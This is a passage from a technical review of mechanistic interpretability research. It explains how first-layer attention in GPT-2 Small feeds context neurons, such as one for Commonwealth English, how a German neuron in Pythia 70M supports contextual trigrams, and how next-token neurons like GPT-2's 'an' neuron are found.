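Normalisation makes the two parts hard to separate, because it divides the whole vector by a number that depends on both. Gibson replaces this number with estimates that keep the parts separate. The estimates work fairly well because token embeddings and position vectors are nearly perpendicular in this model, with cosine similarities below 0.15. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, an independent analysis done by hand, also found the embeddings and position vectors mostly separate. The 50 or so dimensions that matter most for position overlap almost entirely with the 100 directions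 that matter least for the token embeddings. Deleting token information from the 30 most positional dimensions even lowered the model's loss.

The approximate attention weight is then

a_ij ≈ p_ij c(t_j) / D_i, where D_i = Σ_(m ≤ i) p_im c(t_m)

The weights p_ij, the head's positional kernel, sum to one and give the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. The content factor c(t) measures how strongly the head favours token t regardless of position. On 100 random web texts, the approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

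Some first-layer heads have kernels concentrated on the nearest few tokens, and others attend almost evenly to the whole text. The six heads that Gibson combines fall in between. Their kernels decline slowly, so each head averages over dozens of recent tokens.

### Why the denominator is stable

The denominator D_i is the difficult part, because it depends on every token so far. Each earlier token would otherwise contribute separately to the head's output, but adding one with a high attention score increases D_i and so reduces the attention to all the others.

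However, D_i is itself a weighted average of the content factors, and an average over many tokens tends to vary little. Suppose that the earlier tokens are independent draws from one distribution, with the current token held fixed. Then

Var(D_i) = Var(c) × Σ_(j < i) p_ij²

If a head spreads its attention evenly over N tokens, the sum of squares is about 1/N. The standard deviation of D_i is then about 14% of that of c with 50 tokens, and 50% with four. A stable denominator therefore requires a broad kernel, and it helps if c varies little between tokens.

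Words in real text are not independent, since a passage about Jupiter will mention Jupiter again. The formula therefore only explains why stability is plausible, so Gibson measured the denominators. With "the" as the current token, they stayed moderately stable over the course of a text. Across 1,000 web texts, they clustered around a common value at the middle of the model's 1,024-token window. The denominators of heads 0, 6 and 8 varied the most. These heads give stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") more or less weight than other words, and the share of stop words differs between texts.

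The denominators are stable enough to treat as constants. Gibson takes them from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words and uses the same values for every other text. A companion post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, points out that the weights alone don't determine the denominators, which also depend on the text.

### From earlier words to a neuron's input

Let v_h(t) be the vector that head h passes on from token t, and let u be the input weights of a neuron in the first MLP. Once the denominators D_h are constants, the effect of each token on the neuron through the six heads is also a constant:

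r(t) = Σ_h c_h(t) (v_h(t) · u) / (D_h ℓ)

Here ℓ is the standard deviation that the MLP's own normalisation step divides by. It changes little when the current token and position are fixed, so Gibson treats it as a constant as well. The six kernels are similar enough to replace with a single median kernel p_j, which gives

context contribution ≈ Σ_(j ≤ i) p_j r(t_j)

Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. We call r(t) the neuron's context score for token t, because the paper's name, "token contribution", could be confused with the contribution of the current token's embedding.

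Suppose the model is reading "my favourite programme about London and the", and a neuron has positive context scores for British words and negative ones for American words. The numbers below are invented and leave out the final "the", which is the current token and has the same effect in both versions.

| Earlier word | Positional weight | Score (British version) | Product | Score (American version) | Product |
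|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| favourite / favorite | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | −5 | −0.75 |
| programme / program | 0.16 | 5 | 0.80 | −6 | −0.96 |
| about | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| London | 0.18 | 6 | 1.08 | 6 | 1.08 |
| and | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.63 | | −0.63 |

"London" pushes the neuron towards firing in both versions, but the two spellings outweigh it in the American version. Each word contributes much less in a longer passage. If 50 tokens had equal weights, one "London" would add only 0.12, so it would take several British words to give the neuron a strong input.

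The total leaves out the current token's embedding, the other six heads and the neuron's bias, so a positive total does not guarantee that the neuron fires.

### The neuron for Commonwealth English

To find neurons that depend strongly on context, Gibson computes r(t) for every token in the vocabulary and ranks the scores by absolute value. A neuron passes if its 20th-largest score exceeds a threshold (5.0 for the list in the paper's appendix). Using the 20th score presumably excludes neurons that respond strongly to only a few odd tokens.

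Neuron 704 is the paper's main example. Its highest-scoring words include "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "whilst", and its lowest-scoring include "color", "center", "gotten" and "mom". Gibson describes it as separating Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text.

Some of the highest-scoring tokens are word fragments, such as "recogn", "emphas" and "pract", which can be explained by how GPT-2 divides words into tokens. "Recognize" is a single token and is among the neuron's lowest-scoring. GPT-2 probably splits the rarer spelling "recognise" into "recogn" and an ending, which would make the fragment a sign of British spelling. "Isis" also scores highly, perhaps because some British newspapers write the militant group's name that way.

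The neuron responds to subject matter as well as spelling. "London", "BBC", "NHS" and "Sydney" also have high scores, while "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball" have low ones. An American article about the NHS would therefore contain both high- and low-scoring words. Place and dialect usually go together in web text, so separating them may have done little to reduce the model's training loss. Testing this would require passages that combine American spelling with British subjects, and the reverse.

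*Positional kernels of attention heads* compares the neuron to Naive Bayes, a simple method of classifying text that treats words as independent evidence:

log [P(British | text) / P(American | text)] = constant + Σ_j log [P(t_j | British) / P(t_j | American)]

In naive Bayes, each word adds a fixed amount for or against a class, much as r(t) does for the neuron, and the neuron's bias acts like the constant. Because words can count against as well as for, the lowest scores matter as much as the highest. But naive Bayes adds up the evidence, so a long British text gives a more confident answer than a short one with the same proportion of British words. The attention heads average the evidence, so a longer text does not raise the total. They also give less weight to distant words, so the neuron's response should change gradually if an American article follows a long British quotation.

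Neuron 300 has almost the same high-scoring tokens and also responds to British English. The output weights of the two neurons point in opposite directions, so their effects on the residual stream may partly cancel.

### How many neurons, and what they respond to

The paper's abstract mentions "hundreds" of neurons, while its method section sets the threshold to select at least 100. The appendix lists about 155, or 5% of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP. More neurons than this passed the threshold, because the list leaves out those whose top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments and several that encoded offensive stereotypes. For the neurons with published labels, "between one and two hundred" is a safer description than "hundreds".

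The companion post gives a figure of about 100, using the single largest score and the same threshold of 5.0. That rule should normally include more neurons than one based on the 20th-largest score. The paper uses absolute values, so it also counts neurons with strongly negative scores, which could explain some of the difference.

Most of the listed neurons have recognisable topics, including astronomy, American football, cryptocurrency, cooking and legal statutes. Others respond to a style of writing. For example, neuron 760 has high scores for "kinda", "anyway" and "annoying", and neuron 1797 has high scores for "unto", "thereby" and "thy". Several neurons often share a topic. More than a dozen concern programming, and their top tokens overlap heavily.

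The labels may be inaccurate. Gibson gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron and asked it to name the topic, with instructions to be strict "but not too strict". It labelled neuron 2585 "Marxist Theory". The neuron's list includes "Marx" and "capitalist", but also "thou", "hast" and "sacred", which suggests that the neuron may respond to older, formal prose in general. Neuron 1382 is labelled as concerning medical symptoms, but its tokens include "Genius", "famous" and "surprising" as well as "headache" and "malaria".

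The selection rule measures only how much context can change a neuron's input, so some of the listed neurons might be token-in-context features rather than context neurons. Gibson's tests cannot distinguish the two because they always use "the" as the current token.

### Predicted and true contributions

To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at the current position, ran the model, and multiplied the actual combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights to get their true contribution. Over 1,000 random web texts, the predicted and true contributions had a median correlation of 0.9485 across the selected neurons. The approximation left a median of 14.26% of the variance unexplained.

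These two figures together suggest a small systematic error. If the predictions had the right average and scale, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained, but Gibson found 14%. The paper does report a small bias for some neurons but does not explain it.

The 5% error covers only the split between position and content. The correlation is a better measure of the whole method because it also includes the errors from using one kernel for all six heads, constant denominators and a constant normalisation step. Gibson gives a bound on the effect of the 5% error. If a head's possible contributions to a neuron range from −5 to 5, moving 5% of its attention could change the result by at most 0.5. The real change should usually be smaller, since it would reach 0.5 only if all the misplaced attention moved from the lowest-scoring token to the highest-scoring one.

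Gibson also tested the approximation on pairs of texts, one that should activate the neuron and one that should not. For neuron 508, which responds to astronomy, the approximation worked well on both. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution in the Bible, where the share of stop words is unusual. This would happen if the true denominators were lower than the calibrated ones. For example, if a head's denominator is 1.0 in the calibration text but 0.8 in the Bible, its true contribution is 25% larger than predicted.

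All these comparisons cover only the input from six heads, so they don't show how accurately the method predicts whether a neuron fires. They also don't test how switching off a neuron affects the model's predictions.

### What a summary without word order leaves out

The weighted average contains little information about word order. In the table above, swapping "favourite" and "London" would change the total from 2.63 to 2.60, and only because nearer words have slightly more weight. The average is well suited to recognising a dialect, a topic or a programming language, since these differ in how often particular words appear. It is almost useless for distinguishing "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", or for determining which noun a "not" applies to.

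The first MLP has other sources for some of this information. According to *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, heads 3, 4 and 7 seem to attend more strongly to the tokens just before the current one. A neuron could use their output to detect that the previous word was "it", for instance, and the output of the six broad heads to detect the topic.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how a model's loss changes when its attention ignores token order. They recorded each head's average attention from one type of token to another, then replaced every head's output with an estimate based on these averages and on which tokens were in the passage. For comparison, they also ran the original model on shuffled context. The table gives the changes in loss for GPT-2 Small.

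| Text | Order-blind estimate in every head | Shuffled context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | +2.36 | +2.53 |
| Random tokens, part of which then repeats | +9.19 | +7.09 |
| Random tokens without the repetition | −0.82 | +0.20 |

An increase of 2.36 means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls to about a tenth of what it was. The damage is much greater when the model has to continue a repeated sequence, because the correct token then depends on which token followed which. Random tokens without repetition have no order to exploit, and the estimate did no harm there.

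These figures do not contradict Gibson's result, since Adler and colleagues replaced the heads in all twelve layers, and some first-layer heads were among the easiest in the model to predict. But an accurate summary of what six first-layer heads do falls far short of explaining how the model uses context.

### Code, other current tokens and other models

Heads 6 and 8 are a particular problem in programming text, where their denominators are far from their usual values. Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text when studying code, or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators and calibrating each group separately. Either would make the predictions more accurate, but the researcher would have to know in advance which kinds of text matter, which removes some of the advantage of working from weights.

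Fixing the current token as "the" is a more serious restriction because the query depends on the current token, so the content factors can change with it. The positional kernels seem to depend on it only weakly. However, Adler and colleagues list head 10 among the heads that earlier research found to attend to previous copies of the current token. Copies of "the" are common and spread throughout most texts. If the current token were "Jupiter", a few earlier mentions might receive much of the head's attention, and the head would no longer average over the passage. The context scores for "the" are therefore a less certain guide to what a neuron receives at rarer words.

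The derivation also depends on details of GPT-2 Small's first layer. In later layers, a token has no fixed score, because the vector at its position already depends on context. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head in such a model could score one token higher than another at some positions and lower at others, so position and content no longer separate into two factors. Methods that add a position-dependent number to the attention score, such as ALiBi and T5's method, are easier to handle than GPT-2's because normalisation does not mix position with the token.

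Larger models have dialect neurons, though these may capture only part of what the model represents about a dialect. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) compares dialect-selective MLP neurons in two Arabic language models, Fanar and ALLaM, with the directions in the residual stream that lead from Modern Standard Arabic to each dialect. The neurons' outputs only partly covered these directions. The average overlap was larger in ALLaM, but the overlap exceeded that of randomly chosen neurons more consistently in Fanar. In both models, the match was clearest for the Cairo dialect.

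## A neuron for German text and the word endings that depend on it

Gibson could read context scores from GPT-2's weights because the model's first MLP receives the output of the attention layer before it. In the Pythia models, a family of open models from EleutherAI, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same residual stream, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Context neurons can therefore appear only in later layers, where Gibson's method does not apply. Researchers have instead looked for them by comparing neurons' activations on different kinds of text.

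### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as its language, from a model's activations. A probe that uses thousands of neurons may succeed without showing which neurons matter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limited each probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation, and a high score means the neuron tracks the property closely.

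There are too many possible sets of k neurons to try them all. The simplest shortcut is to compute each neuron's average activation on text with and without the property, keep the k neurons whose averages differ most, and train the classifier on those. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the best layer for each property, the average F1 was 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight. Randomly chosen single neurons scored 0.57. A much slower method that searches for the best set did about as well as the shortcut.

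The language dataset consisted of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, and each probe had to separate one language from the other eight. The probes used each neuron's average activation over a whole passage, so a neuron that fires only on French nouns could have passed as a neuron for French. To rule this out, the researchers then recorded the activations on every token. But every passage is parliamentary, so a neuron for French political speech would score as well as one for French in general.

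The search found neurons for French text, Go code, and US patent office documents. The Go neuron, in the model with a billion parameters, fires on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use the same word. These labels are approximate, since the French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments.

To see whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set each one to zero and measured the change in loss. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% and had almost no effect on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The small model has 12,288 neurons and the large one 524,288, so a single neuron affects the loss far less in the larger model, even if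 a probe can still identify the language from it.

### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, investigated how the rest of the smallest Pythia model uses its neuron for German, neuron 669 in layer 3. The model has six layers, numbered from zero, so only two come after layer 3.

They collected 10,000 of the neuron's activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 of these, and tested it on the rest, where it reached an F1 of 0.97. A neuron that fires on anything other than English could score just as well on this test, and Gurnee and colleagues later found many such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The earlier probes, which compared German with eight other languages, are better evidence that the neuron is specific to German.

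Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, which removes the German signal but keeps the activation within its normal range. This raised the loss on German text by over 10%. Some of that increase may come from the mismatch between the German words and the activation typical of English that later layers receive with them.

The neuron's output weights explain part of its effect. Multiplying them by the matrix that produces the logits shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit. Quirke and colleagues did this for 188 common German tokens and 188 common English ones, leaving out tokens common in both languages. The neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones. Even without later layers, it would make German words more likely after German text.

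### A word ending, token by token

The neuron also helps the model complete particular German sequences. Quirke and colleagues studied trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens, and had the model predict the third token from the first two. They call a trigram contextual if later layers complete it only when the German neuron is active.

The plural of "Problem" is "Probleme" in German and "Problems" in English. As an invented example, suppose the passage so far is in German and the model splits "Probleme" into the tokens "Pro", "blem" and "e".

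At "Pro", attention in the first three layers has brought in evidence from the earlier words, and the German neuron fires. The word could still become "Produkt" or "Prozent". At "blem", the neuron fires again, and attention has also brought in the previous token, "Pro". The last two layers use the current token, the previous token and the language to raise the logit for "e". If a researcher fixes the German neuron at its average activation on English text, these layers still receive "Pro" and "blem", but without the German signal "e" loses much of its advantage over "s".

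To find real cases, Quirke and colleagues searched German text for predictions that were good in the normal model and became much worse when they ablated the neuron. They kept those where more of the damage came through later layers than from the neuron's own output. They then checked that the last few tokens were enough to produce the effect. For each trigram, they made prompts by putting it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. These prompts are recognisably German but meaningless, so the model can't use meaning to infer the ending.

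This gave them 189 trigrams. In the fully trained model, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. They had selected trigrams that the model predicts well, so the starting loss was low and doubling it may be a smaller effect than it sounds. For example, if the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of the correct token falls from 82% to 67%.

According to the paper's abstract, "late-layer neurons" recognise these trigrams, but Quirke and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the contextual n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. Several neurons probably combine to recognise "Pro" followed by "blem", and each of them also responds to other sequences.

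### Separating direct and indirect effects

The German neuron can change a prediction in two ways. Its output goes into the residual stream and contributes to the logits directly, and later layers also read that output and change their own. If a is the neuron's activation, w its output weights, and L(a) the combined output of everything in the later layers, then the final residual stream is

r = r_0 + a w + L(a)

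where r_0 stands for everything else. To separate the two effects, Quirke and colleagues saved the outputs of the later layers from one run of the model and inserted them into another. Here g is the neuron's normal activation and e its average on English text.

| Run | Neuron's own output | Later layers' output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | g w | L(g) |
| Direct effect only | e w | L(g), saved from the normal run |
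| Indirect effect only | g w | L(e), saved from the ablated run |
| Full ablation | e w | L(e) |

Each effect is the increase in loss over the normal run. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because the model normalises r before computing the logits and the loss is not linear in the logits.

On German text in general, both effects were large. On the 189 trigrams, nearly all of the damage came through the later layers. But Quirke and colleagues had chosen only trigrams with a larger indirect effect, so this result shows that such trigrams exist, not how common they are. They acknowledge that they picked n-grams for which the neuron matters, and that the neuron may have other uses they did not find.

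The indirect effect also includes every path through a later attention sublayer. The German neuron fires at many positions, and attention could carry its output between positions before an MLP uses it. A finer test would restore only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, and keep the others at their values from the ablated run.

### Gating or addition

Quirke and colleagues describe the later neurons as active only if the German neuron is active. This would make the German neuron a gate and the later neurons conjunctive, like the first ReLU example at the start of the report. But Gurnee and colleagues describe a case that needs no gate. "Die" is a word in English, German and Dutch, and a model could represent "Die" in Dutch text as the sum of a feature for the token and a feature for Dutch. Similarly, the German neuron and the trigram might each raise the logit for "e" by a fixed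 amount.

The direct and indirect runs rule out that the neuron helps with these trigrams only by promoting German tokens itself, but they do not show whether its effect does more than add to the trigram's. A later neuron could respond to the German signal alone, whatever the current word, and further boost common German endings. That would count as an indirect effect but would still only add to the effect of the trigram.

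What would settle it is a comparison of four conditions, with the trigram present or absent and the German neuron active or ablated. Write ℓ for the logit of "e" relative to its main competitor, N for the trigram and G for the German signal. The interaction is then

[ℓ(N, G) − ℓ(N, no G)] − [ℓ(no N, G) − ℓ(no N, no G)]

The German signal's effect on the logit when the trigram is present, minus its effect when the trigram is absent, is zero if the two contributions only add up. The difference is positive if the German signal acts as a gate, raising the logit more when the trigram is present.

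The choice of scale matters. Suppose that "e" has one competitor and starts 6 logits behind it, and that the trigram and the German signal each add 3 logits to "e", with no gate.

| Trigram | German signal | Logit difference | Probability of "e" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −6 | 0.2% | 6.00 |
| No | Yes | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| Yes | No | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

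The German signal raises the probability by about 45 percentage points when the trigram is present and by less than 5 when it is absent, which looks like a gate. However, the signal reduces the loss slightly less when the trigram is present. Only the logits show that the German signal and the trigram contribute independently.

Quirke and colleagues report losses, and their trigram tests remove the German signal but keep the trigram. The reverse test would switch the neuron on in English text and check whether the model then predicts "e" after "Pro" and "blem". Until someone compares all four conditions, gating is a plausible reading of their results, but some of the effect may be additive.

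### How the two parts came together in training

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models, called checkpoints, throughout training, so researchers can repeat an experiment at each stage. Around checkpoint 10, Pythia 70M rapidly improved at predicting both English and German text. At the same time, it learned almost all of the 189 trigrams and developed neurons that detect German.

The German neuron's F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, but ablating it before checkpoint 30 had a negligible effect on the trigrams. Their dependence on the neuron then grew slowly for the rest of training. On ordinary German text, ablation raised the loss by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

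Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depend heavily on the neuron, and any group selected that way might show less dependence at other points in training. The neuron also became more important over time for German text as a whole, which was not selected this way.

At first, the German neuron promoted common German tokens, while the n-gram circuits completed particular sequences without it. Quirke and colleagues call the later combination of the two a second-order circuit because the model had already learned its parts. An earlier abstract for *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* says that the German neuron also formed gradually. The F1 scores partly fit that description, because they rose steeply around checkpoint 10 and then more slowly until checkpoint 30.

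*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) presents evidence that language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens most closely, then those of pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five. The German neuron's early role of promoting common tokens fits this order. But the model learned the trigrams during the same rapid improvement, so the checkpoints show little sign of separate stages for single tokens and trigrams. Quirke and colleagues also warn that the timing may partly reflect the training schedule, which gradually increased the size of the weight updates at the start.

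It is unclear why the parts combined. The loss on the trigrams hardly improved after checkpoint 10, so the new dependence did not make the model noticeably better at completing them. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence reduces interference. A model has to recognise far more n-grams than it has neurons, so it represents many of them as overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many unrelated sequences, but the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

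The drawback of superposition is that unrelated text can partly activate the circuit for the wrong n-gram. If the circuit for "Probleme" also needs a German signal, it is less likely to disturb predictions in an English passage. If this explanation is right, most of the benefit would be outside German text, so the loss on German trigrams would not measure it. A direct test would check whether English passages partly activated the trigram circuits less often as those circuits came to depend on the neuron.

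### Whether one neuron is the whole detector

Other neurons besides neuron 669 could also identify German. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at telling German from English. Most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them one at a time did not noticeably change the loss. A few remained and gradually became important. Quirke and colleagues do not know why the model learned so many detectors that it barely used.

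Redundancy among so many detectors could explain why removing one at a time had so little effect. Sparse probing can also miss redundant neurons, because once the probe has selected the best neuron, a second one carrying the same information adds little to the score. Neuron 669 is itself only the last step of a German detector, since earlier layers have to compute the evidence that activates it.

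Research on larger models has found many neurons per language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) examined four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and text in 21 languages. It uses a measure called language activation probability entropy, which starts from how often a neuron fires in each language. If p_l is language l's share after these rates have been rescaled to sum to one, the entropy is

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

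A neuron that fires in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in all 21 languages has an entropy of about 3.04. Neurons with low entropy clustered in the deeper layers, and related languages shared some of them. A neuron that helps with German may therefore also help with Dutch, which comparing only German and English would not show.

This measure depends only on when a neuron fires. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that such methods fail to distinguish a neuron's preference for a language from its importance to the model's performance in that language. Le and Li instead select neurons by relevance and test them by masking. In experiments on English, Chinese and Vietnamese, masking the neurons for one language reduced performance mainly in that language, but also to some extent in the others.

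When Arora and colleagues asked a model for antonyms in several languages, they found many neurons throughout the model that detected particular languages, but no single neuron that could control the output language by itself. Some single neurons perfectly distinguished Arabic prompts from the rest. One of these responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal text, so it seems to depend on both the type of word and the kind of passage.

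Removing many neurons at once has a much larger effect. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal representation towards the language of its answer. Without the top 1,000 of these, LLaMA3-8B often produced gibberish, but sometimes it gave a coherent answer that fitted the question but was in the wrong language, such as English.

Language signals look more concentrated in the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than in individual neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds features for single languages mainly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features makes the model worse at predicting that language but has relatively little effect on others. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ablating just two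 features per language was enough to produce a similarly selective effect. An SAE feature can combine many neurons, so the language signal could still be spread over many neurons.

The same work reports that ablating several French features of Gemma 2 2B together has a synergistic effect on French but not on other languages. One explanation is that the features are redundant, so the remaining ones partly compensate for any that are removed. But contributions that simply add together can also produce synergy when the effect is measured by loss. In the table for "Probleme", removing either contribution raises the loss by 2.36, while removing both raises it by 5.31, which is more than twice as much.

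*LangFIR* (2026) repeats the two-feature ablation in Llama 3.1 8B and finds larger effects in later layers, which it interprets as a sign that information about language is concentrated there. The effects may also be larger because fewer layers remain to compensate for a late ablation. For English, however, removing the two features barely changed the loss in most layers. The paper suggests that this is because English is mixed up with general concepts and spread over many features. The German neuron in Pythia 70M is consistent with this asymmetry, since it strongly promotes German tokens when active but has almost no direct effect on English ones. A model trained mostly on English may predict English by default and need a distinct signal only for other languages.

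## Neurons that predict one word and the contexts that activate them

The German neuron in Pythia 70M raises the logits of many common German words. Other MLP neurons, called next-token neurons, have output weights that promote mainly one token. Their direct effect is the same whatever text activates them, so the remaining questions are which contexts activate them and how information about those contexts reaches them.

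One well-known neuron predicts "an". In 2023, two researchers asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". They found it surprisingly hard to find a prompt for which "an" was the most likely next token, and eventually switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Their prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The first sentence leads the model to expect an article, and it gives "an" a probability of 64%.

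Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes the model predict "a" instead. The researchers copied parts of the computation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, a method called activation patching, and measured how much of the difference each part restored:

recovery = (d_patched − d_lemon) / (d_apple − d_lemon)

Here d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Copying the output of the MLP in layer 31 restored 49%. Copying only neuron 892 in that layer restored 50%, so on this prompt the layer's other neurons together added nothing. The current token is "picked" in both prompts, so the neuron's response must depend on context. Patching other layers suggested that information about the fruit reaches this position around layer 26.

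The neuron's output weights have a large dot product with the embedding of "an". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so this dot product measures how strongly the neuron directly promotes "an". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. But "an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times in the sample, although it was the actual next token 12,000 times.

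### Choosing the article before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, which the model has not yet produced. Spelling does not always indicate that sound, as "an hour" and "a university" show. The noun does not always determine the article either, because the model might put an adjective before it, as in "a ripe apple". In the fruit prompts, the expected noun already appears in the text, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-2 anticipates "apple" or only responds to its earlier appearance.

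*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that do not contain the noun, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The same cause may explain why GPT-2 tends not to predict "an", since "a" is much more common and a safe default.

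Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the planned word, such as "accountant", at the position before the article. These features feed into others that promote "a" or "an". When a model had correctly predicted "an", setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when "a" was the right answer.

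Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planned-word features promote "an" directly through their output weights by repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planned word seems to act largely through later features. Because this test blocks every indirect path at once, it cannot show how much of the effect passes through the "a/an" features in particular. Still, the result is consistent with many different planned words activating the same output feature.

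Hanna and Ameisen point to results similar to those for "an accountant" on prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. These results help answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" involves no planning. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a word.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studied three other models with roughly one to three billion parameters. Kim and Lee found a single direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only to words whose spelling matches their sound, but it also correctly classified almost all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

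Kim and Lee then trained a linear map from the model's state before the article to its state one token later, when it predicts the following word. They ran the map backwards to get a version of the sound direction at the earlier position. Changing the state along that direction reversed 84–90% of article choices in the best layers. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice, though in late layers it might overlap with the direction that promotes "an" itself. The examples were also favourable, because the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word in each. Kim and Lee do not identify which components carry out the computation, so the result does not show that these models have a counterpart of neuron 892.

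### Scoring neurons and attention heads

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, searched for next-token neurons more systematically and asked which attention heads activate them. They gave each neuron i the score

s_i = max_t (w_out,i · e_t)

where w_out,i is the neuron's output weights and e_t is the embedding of token t. In GPT-2 Large, they selected the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, because the neuron that best matches a given token tends to be in a late layer.

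A neuron with a high score strongly promotes at least one token, but it may promote others almost as much. The researchers who found the "an" neuron had already noticed that a neuron for "though" also promotes "however", so they looked for pairs in which neither the neuron nor the token had another match nearly as good. Neo and colleagues' score does not require this.

For the link between a head and a neuron, they use the head attribution score:

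A = h · w_in

Here h is the head's output at the position where the neuron activates, and w_in is the neuron's input weights. The score is zero if the head comes after the neuron. The same kind of dot product gives the context contribution in a first-layer neuron, but a neuron in layer 31 also receives the outputs of 31 earlier MLPs, which the score leaves out.

Neo and colleagues call a head active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean score for heads. An active head therefore scores high relative to other heads, but it may contribute little to the neuron's pre-activation. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation is 6, that earlier MLPs supply most of it, and that the head scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A head with a score of 0.12 would count as active but contribute only 2% of the pre-activation.

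The printed formula also has a small problem when applied to the Pythia models, to which Neo and colleagues extended the analysis. It allows an attention head to activate a neuron in its own layer, which is possible in GPT-2 but not in Pythia, where the attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel.

### From prompts to explanations

To find what activates each neuron, Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and kept the 20 with the highest activations. They removed as much text as possible from the start of each prompt while keeping at least 80% of the activation, and discarded any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. For a neuron that promotes "go", this reduced a news article about a new ballpark in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and".

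Shortening the prompts makes them easier to interpret but favours nearby context. If the topic of a long article supplied 15% of a neuron's activation, shortening the prompt could remove all evidence of the topic's effect. The method is therefore better at finding phrases than at finding the broad, slowly changing contexts that some first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small detect.

Neo and colleagues then looked for heads active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, usually 5 to 15 out of 20. They gave GPT-4 the prompts where a head was active and those where it was inactive, and asked it to explain the difference. To test the explanation, they collected 10 new prompts that strongly activated the neuron and asked GPT-4 to predict, from the explanation alone, whether the head would be active on each one.

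### One word in several contexts

One head activates the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4 explained the active phrases as expressing an approximate time, a range or a comparison. A simpler difference is that only the active phrases contain an "as" before the one the model must predict. A head that attends to an earlier "as" and promotes another would produce the same pattern. Adding an unrelated "as" to the "such as" prompts would help separate the two explanations.

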